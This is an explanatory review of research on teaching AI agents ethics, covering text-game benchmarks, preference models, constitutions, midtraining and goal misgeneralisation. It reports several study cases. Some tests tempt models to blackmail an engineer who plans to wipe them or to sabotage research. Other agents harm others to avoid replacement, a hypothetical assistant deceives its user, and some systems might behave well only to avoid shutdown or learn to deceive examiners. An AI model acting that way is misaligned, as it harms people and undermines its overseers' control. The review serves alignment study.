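In the first of three test games, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk. It loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for the milk. The room also holds 16 babies, five of them crying, but the reward doesn't depend on them. There are 48,620 equally short routes, so the robot can often behave better without losing points. With ethics shaping, it passed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It comforted more than the people in the data did, because reinforcement learning let it plan a route past several crying babies. In a driving game, ethics shaping led the agent to hit far fewer injured cats without significantly more collisions. In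 a second driving game, the agent rescued more elderly people trapped in traffic but drove slightly worse, because it had to change lanes to reach them.

However, Wu and Lin simulated the data instead of collecting it from real people. In the milk game, it came from simulated walkers that moved at random but obeyed two hand-written rules, to avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones, 95% of the time. In the first driving game, their rule put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions. The experiments therefore show that an agent can recover rules from behaviour that follows them, but they do not test the assumption that real people behave ethically enough to learn from. If most drivers speed on an empty road, the method could reward speeding, and it could penalise a good deed that few people do.

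### A conscience for text games

A classifier trained on what people say about acts can label an act as wrong even if people often do it. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player reads a description and types commands. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling the morally significant acts. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An act counts as bad if it has a bad aspect, even when something else might justify it.

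The games' own rewards were a poor moral guide. When human experts played to win, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The researchers kept these labels for testing. The agent's "artificial conscience" was a separate language model that had learned from people's judgements of everyday situations. It scored each action the agent was considering, and if the immorality score passed a threshold, the agent subtracted 10 from its estimate of the action's value:

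Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10

This was enough to rule out most flagged actions.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained on game reward alone | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| With the artificial conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| With the true labels as its conscience | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. Subtracting half a point from the reward for each flagged act, as a hand-designed moral reward would, worked less well and left immorality at 2.15. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a reward can depend on an action's consequences, whereas the conscience had to be applied before they were known.

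These agents completed less than 4% of the games. Human experts who finished them took few unnecessary immoral actions but still scored 14.12 for immorality, so finishing seems to require some wrongdoing. The experiment therefore cannot show how much a conscience would reduce the progress of an agent capable of finishing.

The conscience was also often inaccurate. It was right 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions, and its input was only a short sentence such as "I take lamp", which leaves out who owns the lamp. Later models are much better at judging descriptions. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found that GPT-4, given a few examples, came within 1.1% of the best specially trained model on a test of everyday morality.

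In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) improved on the original result by changing which actions the agent considered. They used Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, to train the agent's action generator to suggest fewer harmful actions. Harm per unit of progress fell by 25% compared with the earlier conscience, and completion rose slightly. A version trained to favour harmful actions made less progress, so harmful actions did not always help the agent advance.

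They also asked crowd workers to judge 210 of the labelled situations in context. The workers agreed with the original label on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, and with every detail of the label only 24% of the time. Much of what counts as harm in these games therefore depends on who labels it, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that their data lean heavily towards Western norms.

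### The cost of restraint in MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is a larger benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of actions. Labels record ethical violations such as deception and killing, harm to other characters' wellbeing, and gains in power, including money and social influence.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran the benchmark's original kinds of agent on ten of the games and added a method of their own. Their method leaves a trained agent unchanged and mixes its choices with those of a moral classifier:

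P(a) = (1 − α) × P_task(a) + α × P_moral(a)

At α = 0 the agent's choices depend only on the game, and at α = 1 they depend only on the classifier's judgement. The table reports violations and power-seeking relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Share of available points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on game reward alone | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
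| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Mixed with a classifier, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier only, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |

Training with a conscience reduced violations by about a third and points by 7%, but the agent still behaved no better than one choosing at random. The equal mixture reduced violations slightly more, but it also reduced points by nearly half. The classifier alone scored no better than chance.

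The totals understate what the newer method can do, because each mixed agent was steered away from only one kind of wrong. At α = 1, the agent steered away from killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the agent trained with a conscience. But Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer deception as the alternative to violence. They also used the method to steer the agent trained with a conscience towards wrongdoing, and its violations rose, for some kinds almost to the level of the agent trained on game reward alone.

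### Ratings of a language model's answers

Developers of language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person compares two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. From many such choices, a second model, the preference model, learns to give each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

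so a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Raters do not have to define honesty or kindness, as long as they can recognise the better answer.

Training on human ratings rewards answers that raters approve of, which are not always correct. If raters cannot check a medical claim, they may prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, and training will then favour confidence. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) adds that the judgements in the training data may differ from those of the people who later use the model.

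Scores can also become unreliable in situations that raters never saw. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study from Anthropic, which develops Claude. They used a preference model to pick out examples of good conduct by AI agents, and it did worse than asking a language model whether the agent had behaved properly. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in agents.

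### Training on written principles

People can also write down the standard they want a model to meet. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a combination of background values and explicit rules.

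In one method, Constitutional AI, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. If someone asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, the model might first explain how, then criticise that answer for helping to invade the partner's privacy, and rewrite it to suggest talking to the partner. The model trains on these revisions. Then a model, instead of human raters, compares answers according to the principles, and its choices supply the reward for further training.

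Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason from a written policy before it answers. To prepare the training examples, developers show a model the relevant policy, and the model explains how it applies. They then remove the policy and train on the reasoning and the answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that the aim is for the model to identify the relevant policies itself, so that nobody has to include a long document with every request.

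Both methods depend on how a model interprets the text. *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes that judges may disagree when applying a vague rule, such as being "good and respectful", but should mostly agree when applying a precise one. Its method rewards a model when its stated principles match its behaviour. The model can get this reward by changing either its behaviour or its stated principles. Changing only the stated principles makes the model more honest about its behaviour without improving that behaviour.

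### Good conduct or the reasons for it

A developer can train a model on examples of good conduct alone or include the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two using tests that tempt a model to do wrong. In one, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an employee who is about to wipe the agent is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail the employee. In the others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

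They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. For a second set, they generated new examples by instructing the AI to think carefully about ethics, honesty and human oversight, then removed the instruction before training. The AI behaved well in both sets, but in the second it also discussed its ethical reasons. In a third set, a user with an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave a thoughtful answer based on Anthropic's constitution. The amounts of training data below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

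| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour, so it had learned more than how to pass these three tests.

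The content of the answers clearly mattered, since both of the first two sets described resisting temptation. But the sets differed in more than their reasons. The instruction also called for openness and for leaving final decisions to humans, which could have changed the answers in other ways. These results are therefore better evidence that thoughtful answers make good training data than that the model adopted the reasons in them.

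Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, separated the effect of reasons from that of conduct more cleanly. Before fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, they trained models on documents that discussed a set of principles and the reasons for them. In a simple demonstration, they trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second became more pro-American in its political opinions. Only the explanations differed, so they must have determined which value each copy learned from the stated preferences.

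They also tried this on agents that faced replacement and could do harm to prevent it, using two of Alibaba's Qwen models. These are the rates of misbehaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Good answers with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the principles, then good answers | 5% | 7% |

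Neither the documents nor the good answers alone came close to the result in the last row. Adding the documents helped less as the number of good answers grew. When Li and colleagues used as many as 80,000, Qwen3 approached zero misbehaviour with or without the documents.

A further experiment compared three versions of a text with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third was as long as the second but gave more detailed rules instead of reasons. Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the rules alone, so detail and reasons both help. Reasons did more than detail to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time after training on the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons.

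Other laboratories have had mixed results from training on documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a model trained on 230,000 stories and articles about AI systems that chose well, including their reasons for rejecting the alternative. The model did better on questions similar to the stories, but in agent tests it behaved no better than a model trained without these documents. In most conversation tests, training on documents about badly behaved AI worked just as well. This may be because the model's later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning but included no examples of good conduct. However, Anthropic found that stories about well-behaved AI helped even when the later training was mostly general conversations, so the content of the documents may matter too.

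Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. Training on conversations in which the model showed the desired traits improved its results on all four alignment tests, while training on documents about the traits improved most of them. Early versions trained on documents could list the right values but did not reliably act on them. The researchers also wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example conversation they gave it was reasonable, but so many showed the model asking for clarification that it began to do so even when asked "What is 1+1?"

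Rewarding conduct can also work well without documents that explain it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations in fields such as law, health and business. Each came with criteria for a good response, based on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The model beat an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 separate tests, including MACHIAVELLI, and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. A third model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests the researchers compared. The improvement therefore came from what they rewarded rather than the conversations. Refusals in everyday conversations also rose slightly,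 from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Nobody has compared all these methods on the same model. Anthropic's weak result from training on conduct alone came from having the model imitate good conduct in one narrow kind of situation, whereas OpenAI rewarded good conduct in many kinds. Reasons seem most useful when the examples don't make clear what the model should learn from them. Kutasov and colleagues found that combining principles with examples worked best.

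### Human habit and what is right

Like children, agents that learn from people can learn the wrong ethics. In a slave-owning society, an agent would learn from ordinary conduct that slavery is normal, raters would approve of answers that defended it, and the people who wrote the agent's principles might treat it as normal too.

One reply is that people often hold standards they fail to meet, so an agent can learn to do better than its teachers. Many people who lie would still write that lying is wrong. A written text can also raise the standard. The final rewrite in Anthropic's advice data turned the model's own first attempts into much better training examples, although "better" here means closer to Anthropic's constitution. This reply therefore helps only if the constitution is right.

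Another reply is that hand-written rules also come from people, so the objection applies to every method. This is true, but some methods make mistakes easier to find. A critic can point to a bad sentence in a published constitution, whereas a bad assumption spread across thousands of ratings may go unnoticed.

A third reply is to let more people decide. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the choice of values for advanced AI should draw on public deliberation and democratic input, and OpenAI says it is developing ways for the public to comment on its Model Spec. Wider participation would make the choice fairer and could expose the blind spots of a small group, but it would not correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares.

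Each of these methods also needs someone to write rules, even those that seem to rely on learning alone. Researchers choose which features an inferred reward can contain. The students who labelled the text games followed a scheme that already ranked murder as worse than theft. OpenAI's reward for good conduct began with a list of 15 traits and written criteria for each conversation. These rules are much less detailed than instructions for every situation would be, and the model has to learn how to apply them. A critic can start to identify the moral views that went into an agent by reading these rules, but has to test the agent to find out what it learned.

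## Why good conduct in training does not show which principle was learned

Training rewards an agent for what it does in the situations it meets. Two policies that choose the same actions in all of those situations earn the same reward, so the reward cannot distinguish them. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. An agent with a perfect record may have learned the principle its designers wanted, or a different one that has not yet made it act differently.

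### Three principles that agree in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma and its state is what each player did in the last round. There are four states and two actions in each, so the agent could have any of 2⁴ = 16 fixed policies. Eight of these cooperate after mutual cooperation. If the agent has one of the eight and opens by cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, both players keep cooperating and the other three states never occur. All eight policies therefore produce the same record, even though one always cooperates and another would defect forever after a single defection by either player.

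A designer can rule out some of these policies by starting games from other states. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, where they fine-tuned a small language model on the game with the same payoffs as in the earlier example. But no starting state separates "always cooperate" from "maximise the joint payoff", because both principles require cooperation in all four states. Cooperating raises the joint payoff, which is the utilitarian reward described earlier, by 2 points whatever the partner does.

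A weaker principle, "never defect against a cooperator", requires cooperation only in the two states where the partner has just cooperated. Four of the 16 policies comply with it, including tit for tat. An agent that cooperates in every state therefore satisfies all three principles, and watching it play this game for longer would not show which one it had learned.

Different payoffs can separate them. Tennant and colleagues also used a game called Iterated Defective Coordination:

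| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Here both players do best if both choose the action labelled "defect". The joint payoff is 8 if both defect, 2 if both cooperate and 0 if they differ. If the partner will defect with probability q, A can expect a joint payoff of 8q by defecting and 2(1 − q) by cooperating, so defecting is better whenever q is above one fifth. In the tests, the partner moved at random, which makes q one half in every state. Defecting then yields 4 on average and cooperating yields 1. The three principles recommend these actions to A:

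| Last round | Always cooperate | Maximise the joint payoff | Never defect against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| A defected, B cooperated | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| A cooperated, B defected | Cooperate | Defect | Either |
| Both defected | Cooperate | Defect | Either |

"Always cooperate" and "maximise the joint payoff" now require different actions in all four states. "Never defect against a cooperator" requires cooperation in two states and allows either action in the other two.

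The choice of partner also affects what a test can show. If B always repeats its own last move, an agent that maximises the joint payoff will match that move, so it will never defect against a cooperator. If B plays tit for tat, the same agent should defect even after mutual cooperation, provided the game is likely to continue. The pair loses 2 points in that round, but B then copies the defection and they gain 6 points in every later round. Two players who refuse to defect against a cooperator would stay at mutual cooperation, the poorer outcome, for as long as the game lasted.

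When Tennant and colleagues gave this game to the model they had fine-tuned to maximise the joint payoff, it almost always cooperated. They suggest that it had learned a general bias towards cooperation, because cooperating was always best in training, though it may have been unable to take the partner's last move into account. A model could also have learned to favour a particular label. In training, cooperating was called "action1" and defecting "action2". When the researchers swapped the meanings, a model trained to be selfish looked highly moral because it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating.

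### When an agent pursues the wrong goal competently

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may stop acting competently, or it may skilfully pursue a goal nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls the second failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent still acts capably in the new environment, but it earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one in training.

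Comparing two probabilities makes "appears to pursue" precise. The first is how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward, and the second is how likely the path would be if the agent were a simple mechanism with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent's reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second. A robot that gets stuck in a corner has failed, but this is not goal misgeneralisation because its path is more likely for a mechanism with no goal.

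Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system and add that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Its behaviour there must also fit some other goal that fitted its behaviour in training. They do not require the system to represent this goal internally or to want anything. They distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, in which the reward is wrong because it favours something the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right in every training situation, but more than one goal would earn it.

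Langosco and colleagues' main demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the levels varied but the coin was always at the right-hand end. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

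The agent learned to handle new obstacles because the levels varied, but it could not learn from them that the coin mattered, because the coin was always in the same position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. Even without this change, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so it had learned something about the coin, though not enough to change course for it.

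Other experiments in the same study produced different mistakes. An agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key helped it earn reward. When keys became plentiful, the agent treated them as a goal in themselves and collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

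Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example conversations in which a computer asked for the values of the unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3, then worked out the answer. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when asked to work out 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it. The examples fitted both the intended rule, to ask for whatever is missing, and a rule of always asking something first. Gemini's later requests for clarification about 1 + 1 look like the same kind of error.

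Agents that learn from others can go wrong in this way too. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside an expert that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It kept following even though it could observe that it was losing points. If it had learned to find the right order by watching a reliable partner, it should have stopped following this one.

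It can be hard to tell from conduct alone whether a reward was wrong or merely incomplete. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would cause harm" lead to the same response. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the model had learned what it was rewarded for.

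More varied training works as a remedy only if designers think of the right things to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to arrange Alice's social life before a pandemic, when she always meets friends in restaurants. Because nobody thought to include a pandemic in its training, it might go on booking restaurants once one begins, and even mislead her about the risk of infection to get her to agree. They also describe a system that behaves well only because it expects people to shut it down otherwise. During training, it would behave exactly like a system with the intended goal.

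Researchers set up most of these examples deliberately, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so they show that goal misgeneralisation happens but give little evidence of how often. The concept also provides no way to predict which goal an agent will learn when several fit its training.

### Predicting the goal from the training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to make that prediction. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents learned one goal, and others then learned a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering every pairing of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal.

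The agents had fairly consistent preferences in these choices, even though the reward in training had not specified which object to prefer. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, so an agent did not simply pursue whatever its latest training had rewarded.

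To explain these patterns, Brown and Young model an agent as attaching a value to each feature and adding up the values of an object's features. The chance that it chooses object A over object B depends on the difference between their total values, through the same formula that turns a preference model's scores into a predicted human choice. Training on a goal raises its total value towards a fixed level, roughly as follows:

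w′ = w + (L − v) × Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

Here w is the list of numbers behind the agent's feature values, φ records which features the goal has, v is the goal's current total value and L is the target level in training. The matrix S describes how easily the agent learns about each feature and how much learning about one affects another. The formula closes the gap between v and L, making the largest changes to the features that are easiest to learn about.

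In the simplest case, all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, so the goal's features share the increase equally. Suppose L is 4 and every value starts at 0. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a red ring:

| | After training on the red cross | After further training on the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 2 | 3 |
| Value of cross | 2 | 2 |
| Value of ring | 0 | 1 |
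| Total for the red cross | 4 | 5 |
| Total for the red ring | 2 | 4 |

The red ring already has a value of 2 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds only 2 more, half to red and half to ring. The extra value for red also raises the value of the red cross, which ends up higher than that of the red ring. In a maze with both objects, this agent would go to the red cross about 73% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded it only for reaching red rings.

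Brown and Young's agents showed both effects in this example. A feature that appeared in both goals gained value, and it reduced how much value the new feature gained. The full model uses 57 adjustable numbers to predict the preferences of 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. It also did better than a version that used only the last stage. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had a fairly small effect overall.

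An agent's goals can therefore be predicted to some extent even when the reward is consistent with several, because the training history and the features the agent learns most easily help determine which goal it adopts. Predicting a moral principle this way would be much harder. Brown and Young used one kind of neural network in one kind of maze, and they knew in advance that colour and shape were the features to consider. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Brown and Young's findings still give designers a reason to examine everything an agent has learned, since values from early training may persist despite later moral training.

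### Tests that imitation should fail

If designers cannot yet predict what a model has learned, they have to test for it. Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing a language model's moral competence. The first, which they call the *facsimile problem*, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Its training data probably include the standard dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them, so it may be repeating a good answer from memory. Haas and colleagues therefore want to use cases that models have not seen before. One of their examples, described in UAB Reporter, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on familiar patterns might condemn this as incest without checking whether the usual objections to incest apply.

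A moral verdict can depend on many considerations at once, and their importance changes with the context. This problem is called *moral multidimensionality*. It means that a single case cannot show which considerations a model responded to, so Haas and colleagues propose test questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and others not. In May's example of lying to a spouse, a tester could change the reason for the lie and, separately, the day of the week.

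Moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life (*moral pluralism*), so it is unclear what the right answer to a test should be. Haas and colleagues suggest that solving this problem may take a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures, and do not think a better-designed question could solve it.

Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test tries to expose mere imitation, for example by rewording a question or changing the format of the answer. They cite research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. A confirmatory test looks for signs of competence, such as a verdict that changes when a morally relevant fact changes. A model needs to pass both kinds, because one that gave the same verdict on every case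 would pass any rewording test, and one that changed its verdicts at random would sometimes pass a confirmatory test.

Few existing tests are this demanding. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethics of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a supposedly correct standard. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and only three tested whether it could tell that it needed more information before judging.

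### Applying values to particular cases

A model that has learned a principle should apply it as well as endorse it. For example, if it rates fairness as very important, it should also tend to judge unfair acts harshly. Nunes and colleagues (2024) compared models' abstract values with their judgements of concrete cases and found almost no link between the two, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT, a research group that studies machine intelligence and ethics.

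This undermines the use of questionnaires to find out what a model values, but the models may still have judged concrete cases sensibly and only described their own values poorly, as people sometimes do. The models are also now several generations old.

In July 2026, RIET Lab published a test of whether twelve leading models could reason from a moral principle to a verdict on a particular case. The scores were low, but follow-up experiments traced much of the shortfall to the required answer format and the framing of the task. A poor result can therefore mislead testers just as a good one can, because a model that has the ability may still fail a badly designed test.

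Even a model that reasons well about a case may not act on its reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues argue that language models' understanding of morality far exceeds their moral behaviour. They see this gap as an opportunity, because developers could use a model's good judgement to train its conduct.

### Noticing what nobody points out

Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the papers they surveyed tested moral judgement with scenarios in which the morally relevant features already stood out. They identified only one, Hendrycks and colleagues' work on text adventures, that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered. An agent working through a company's email has to notice for itself that one message out of hundreds raises a moral problem.

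Kilov and colleagues tested how much this help matters. Their first experiment used 12 scenarios from earlier research, in which the moral features were easy to see. Six language models and a group of ordinary people explained which features of each scenario mattered and why, what they concluded, and what else they would want to know. The researchers chose the best of several human answers to each scenario, which favoured the human group, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five measures. GPT-4o did best at identifying moral features, with a lead equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons against the human answers.

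The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details added. Several models now did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. The models could not have memorised these scenarios, so the unfamiliar material, as well as the added distractions, may explain the drop. Either explanation is a reason not to treat the first scores as evidence of competence. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can notice.

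Irrelevant details can also change a model's moral judgement. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that incidental emotional content shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases that were not very ambiguous.

The paper itself gives a more favourable picture. It re-examines MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers wrote checklists of the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Models had scored poorly when they wrote free analyses, so Zhu and Lazar, who wrote the paper, asked them to write checklists instead. These figures show how much of the philosophers' checklists each model covered, weighted by importance:

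| Model | Free analysis | Its own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models had evidently learned of many considerations that they left out of their free analyses. Some of the philosophers' checklists were also too specific. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote them to meet the benchmark's own standard of generality, the free analyses' scores rose by an average of 18.4 percentage points.

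But the checklist task hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B, a small early model, did better on it than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task may mainly measure how well a model can list the kinds of consideration that usually come up in dilemmas, which it could learn by imitation. The prompt also identifies the situation as a moral problem and includes an instruction to be thorough. The free analyses are closer to what an agent has to do, since they depend on which considerations a model raises when it isn't asked to list them all. The stronger models did clearly better on those.

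### Whether reliable conduct is enough

One objection is that it doesn't matter which principle an agent learned as long as it behaves well. People seldom have principles they can state. Friends trust someone who has kept promises for years, even though that person may have no idea how to define the exceptions. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, points out that someone can be terrible at understanding reasons and still be intuitively disposed to do the right thing. Stopping to reason about whether to rescue a drowning friend could even count against a person. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that large language models are too opaque for philosophers to expect to see inside artificial moral agents, and that philosophers should instead judge these agents by functional criteria such as sensitivity to context.

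This reply is right that an agent does not need to be able to state its principles. Principled behaviour, as defined earlier, requires only that an agent keep responding to the same moral consideration when circumstances change, and an inarticulate person can do that. Being able to state a principle is also poor evidence of following it, particularly in a language model trained on thousands of statements of principle.

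The weakness of the reply is that passing tests does not show that an agent is "reliable". An agent that misbehaves 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a lapse, so testers who see a perfect score cannot confidently rule out a failure rate that high. At that rate, the agent would be expected to misbehave 3,000 times in a million decisions. Even this calculation assumes that the agent's later work resembles the tests. The CoinRun agent could have passed any number of tests with the coin at the end of the level without showing what it would do when the coin was elsewhere.

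People trust a friend not only because of how the friend has behaved, but also because they can assume that the friend's mind works much like their own. Someone who has been kind in familiar situations will therefore probably recognise cruelty in a strange one. People have less reason to assume this about an artificial agent, which may have learned to respond to a label or to the order of the options. An agent's mistake can also affect far more people than one person's mistake, because a developer may run the same model, with the same mistake, in millions of conversations.

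A record of good conduct is enough when designers can list the situations an agent will face and test it in all of them. A machine that sorts parcels, for example, does not need moral competence. Lazar argues that general-purpose agents do need it, because nobody could write rules for everything they will face, and having people review every choice would defeat the purpose of using them. Haas and colleagues value moral competence partly because it "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

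Tests of competence still measure only conduct, so they cannot prove which principle an agent follows. They can rule out rival explanations, and do so best in cases where those explanations predict different actions. One round of Defective Coordination with a partner that moves at random can reveal more about an agent that has always cooperated than another thousand rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Shah and colleagues also suggest examining a model's internal computation so that developers can select models that behave well for good reasons, but they warn that this might instead select models that have learned to deceive their examiners.

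## Transfer from simple tasks to complex ones

Small games such as the prisoner's dilemma are convenient for moral training because designers can calculate which action a principle requires in every situation. But the games themselves have little practical use, so the training is useful only if it carries over to tasks with more agents, more options or more realistic detail. Researchers have tested this by changing a game's payoffs, replacing numbers with stories, and having models work in groups.

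### From one game to four others

Tennant and colleagues also tested transfer between games in the study where a selfish model kept choosing "action2". They fine-tuned copies of Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 episodes. One copy received its own game payoff as its reward. Others received the utilitarian reward, the deontological reward, or the deontological reward plus the game payoff. Some trained first on their own payoff and then on a moral reward, which led them to abandon the selfish strategy they had learned.

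The researchers then gave the models four new games and measured *moral regret*, the gap between the highest moral reward a game allows and the moral reward the model earned. A model has no deontological regret if it never defects against a partner who has just cooperated.

The norm against defecting on a cooperator carried over to the new games. The utilitarian model almost always cooperated, so it failed in Defective Coordination.

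That one failure is more informative than the model's success elsewhere. In each of these games, if one player cooperates and the other defects, their joint payoff is the same whichever player cooperates. So against a partner who moves at random, cooperating raises the joint payoff on average when mutual cooperation has a higher total payoff than mutual defection, and lowers it when mutual cooperation has a lower total.

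| New game | The problem it poses | Better action for the joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Cooperating is a player's best choice only if the partner cooperates too | Cooperate |
| Chicken | Each player wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does | Cooperate |
| Bach or Stravinsky | The players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones | No difference |
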